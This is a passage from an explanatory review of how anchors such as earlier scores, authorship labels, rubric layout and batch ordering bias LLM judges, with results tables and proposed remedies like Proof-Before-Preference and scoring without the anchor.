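| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |

Most of the changes were a single point. But a developer who rewrites the rubric and adds a warning at the same time could see a quarter of the scores change even if the warning had no effect.

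A judge's scores can change often without its judgments getting worse. On MT-Bench, Roman numerals changed 51.9% of Qwen3-32B's scores, by about 1.3 points on average, yet the rank correlation with GPT-4.1's scores rose slightly, from 0.696 to 0.716. This is consistent with a shift largely shared across responses, which would matter a great deal for a fixed pass mark but hardly at all for choosing between two responses scored with the same rubric.

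Li and colleagues recommend departing from the usual layout, for example with descending order, letter grades or Roman numerals. They advise against shuffling, which they say tends to lower accuracy for every judge. Their own correlations with human scores only partly support this advice. Across the ten combinations of judge and benchmark with human scores, reversing the order raised the rank correlation in eight, letter grades in five, and Roman numerals and shuffling in three each. For GPT-4o on BiGGen Bench, the shuffled order gave the highest correlation of any layout (0.595, against 0.567 for the usual one). Most of the differences are 0.03 or less and are reported without intervals, so only reversing the order has much support, and its benefit is small.

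None of this measures the effect of an anchor, because the experiment varied the layout and the scored reference separately. Letter grades might weaken the pull of an earlier "2.0", since the judge would have no number to copy. That would change how the judge turns its assessment into a score, but not the assessment itself. Testing this would take four prompts, with and without the earlier score for both number and letter grades.

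### Judging criterion by criterion

A detailed rubric doesn't always protect a judge from anchors, even if each criterion directs it back to the text. The criterion-by-criterion analysis for GPT-4.1 is one example. Tapwal and colleagues provide another for pairs of summaries, using labels about who wrote each one as the cue. They compared a prompt that asks which summary is better overall with one that lists four criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency) before asking for the verdict.

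They also designed a stricter procedure, called Proof-Before-Preference, which works as follows:

1. The judge writes a short note on each summary under each of the four criteria and quotes or cites the passages that support it. It gives no scores and no verdict.
2. The notes are then fixed, and the judge gives each summary a score from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
3. The scores, weighted equally, determine the verdict, and the judge justifies it in one sentence that refers to the notes.

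Basing the verdict on the judge's scores should close the direct route. In the earlier worked example, a stated verdict for B made the judge lean towards B, even though its assessments stayed at 4.2 for A and 3.6 for B. A judge that had to add up its scores would choose A. The procedure shouldn't help when a reference lifts B's assessment above A's, because the scores would then favour B. The published prompts also show the label beside each summary while the judge writes its notes, so a label could still influence the notes.

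The same model wrote both summaries in each pair, as paraphrases of each other. Two human annotators checked 100 of the pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. The table shows how often, out of 1,000 pairs, five open-weight judges preferred the summary that the true labels attribute to an LLM, without the labels and with them.

| Judge | Overall verdict | Four criteria listed | Proof-Before-Preference |
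|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 → 1,000 | 97 → 680 | 34 → 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 → 860 | 110 → 660 | 37 → 42 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 → 1,000 | 206 → 920 | 93 → 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 → 750 | 168 → 867 | 58 → 68 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 → 1,000 | 142 → 805 | 50 → 51 |

Listing the criteria helped only when there were no labels. In that case, the judges called most pairs ties, as the annotators did. With labels, ties fell to between 8% and 22%, and most of the remaining verdicts went to the same summary. For all five judges, the labels changed more verdicts under the criteria prompt than under the overall prompt. The criteria prompt calls for only a verdict and a few sentences of explanation, so the judges may not have worked through the criteria in writing before they chose.

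With the labels swapped, the judges still preferred the same summary in 750 to 1,000 of the overall verdicts, so the labels pushed them towards one fixed answer. This settles most of the earlier doubt about what these judges were following. The paper's breakdown of the shifts under swapped labels doesn't match these counts, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

Under Proof-Before-Preference, the labels moved at most 10 verdicts in 1,000 towards the summary labelled as an LLM's. The paper's label-following measure still reaches 0.77 for Qwen2.5-7B because it counts only the 13 verdicts that moved, 10 of them towards the label.

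That stability is impressive but partly reflects the high number of ties. The judges called 82% to 94% of pairs ties without labels, and about as many with them. A judge that always answered "tie" would score perfectly on pairs like these but would be useless on pairs with a real difference. A next experiment could use pairs in which one summary is known to be better, put the label on the worse one, and check both whether the label changes the verdict and whether the judge still finds the better summary. Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they report no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different seeds, and that they did not measure the cost of the procedure, which needs several steps for every pair.

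They also tested summaries padded with redundant text or rewritten in a more confident tone. These changes alter the response itself, so they aren't anchors, but they show how a list of criteria can affect the judge's verdict. The criteria prompt moved 8% to 14% of verdicts towards the altered summary, the overall prompt 4% to 11%, and Proof-Before-Preference at most 2%. A criterion such as completeness or fluency gives the judge a reason to reward padding or confidence.

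### Personality prompts against threshold priming

Judges that read a batch of search results tend to score a passage lower after excellent passages than after irrelevant ones. Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this effect by giving the judge a personality. They had GPT-o4-mini list keywords for the high and low end of each of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), then write an instruction telling a model to imitate such a person. The idea comes from psychology, where some studies find that people high in openness are less prone to priming. If it works on a judge, it should make the judge's standard more consistent from passage to passage.

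The table shows, for five of the ten personalities, in how many of the eight batch designs each one reduced priming.

| Personality | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low neuroticism | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Low conscientiousness | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| High openness | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| High agreeableness | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| High conscientiousness | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Across all ten personalities, the prompts reduced priming in 60 of 80 cases for Llama 3 8B, 49 for Llama 3 70B and 27 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Almost any personality seemed to help the smallest model, while most failed to reduce priming in GPT-3.5 Turbo. High agreeableness helped in every design for both Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This pattern looks more like the effect of adding a paragraph of instructions than the effect of a psychological trait.

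The best of ten prompts will look good partly by chance, especially because the eight designs draw on the same queries. Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether the scores became more accurate, which matters because a judge that gave every passage the same score would show no priming. Personality prompts are therefore a weak remedy on present evidence.

### Leaving the anchor out

The surest remedy is to keep the anchor out of the prompt, which blocks both routes. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this the direct safeguard for metadata that the judge doesn't need. For an earlier score, this means removing the score, the attempt number and any mention of a revision, since the mention alone lowered the score GPT-4.1 gave the creative-writing text. For earlier items, it means judging each item in a fresh context. The main drawback is the added cost, since batching saves tokens.

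The cost in accuracy depends on what the anchor knows that the judge doesn't. For an earlier score we can work out when it's worth keeping. Suppose, as before, that the judge's own reading has error variance a² and the earlier score has error variance b², both unbiased and independent. A judge that moves a fraction w of the way to the earlier score has an error variance of

(1 − w)²a² + w²b²

This is lower than a², the variance without the earlier score, whenever

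b²/a² < (2 − w)/w

The slope in the summary probe was 27%, and for a pull of that size the right-hand side is 6.4. The earlier score would then improve the judgment on average even if its typical error were 2.5 times the judge's own. For the 51% slope under step-by-step analysis, the limit falls to about 1.7 times. If the assumptions hold, judges can therefore gain from fairly poor earlier scores.

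In a revision workflow, earlier scores are mostly a poor guide to the current draft. The earlier score belongs to an earlier draft, so it's too low for a draft that has improved. Only failing drafts come back for review, which biases the scores further. If the same model gave the earlier score, it probably made some of the same mistakes, so its errors aren't independent. A penalty for the mere presence of a failing score, like the one that remained after the warning, adds error whatever the number is.

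When an earlier score carries independent information, the developer can have the judge score the response without seeing it, then average the two scores in code, weighting each by how reliable it has been. This avoids an unknown pull from the prompt and leaves the judge's own score available for checking. Adjusting scores outside the prompt also works for a judge that marks too harshly, as in the physics essays, where scored examples reduced every judge's average error. A correction fitted to a few human-marked scripts and applied afterwards could recover much of that gain, although nobody in that study tried it.

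Arithmetic can't replace a reference answer, because the judge needs to read its content. In the finance experiment, a human reference helped the judges most on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Past cases can also show a judge how a policy is applied, such as how generously a shop treats refund requests that its written rules leave to discretion. Without them, the judge has to guess. A developer could remove the score from a reference answer more easily than any other part. Li and colleagues found that a full-mark reference improved agreement with human scores, but every reference in their experiment carried a score, so we don't know whether the same text would have done as well without one.
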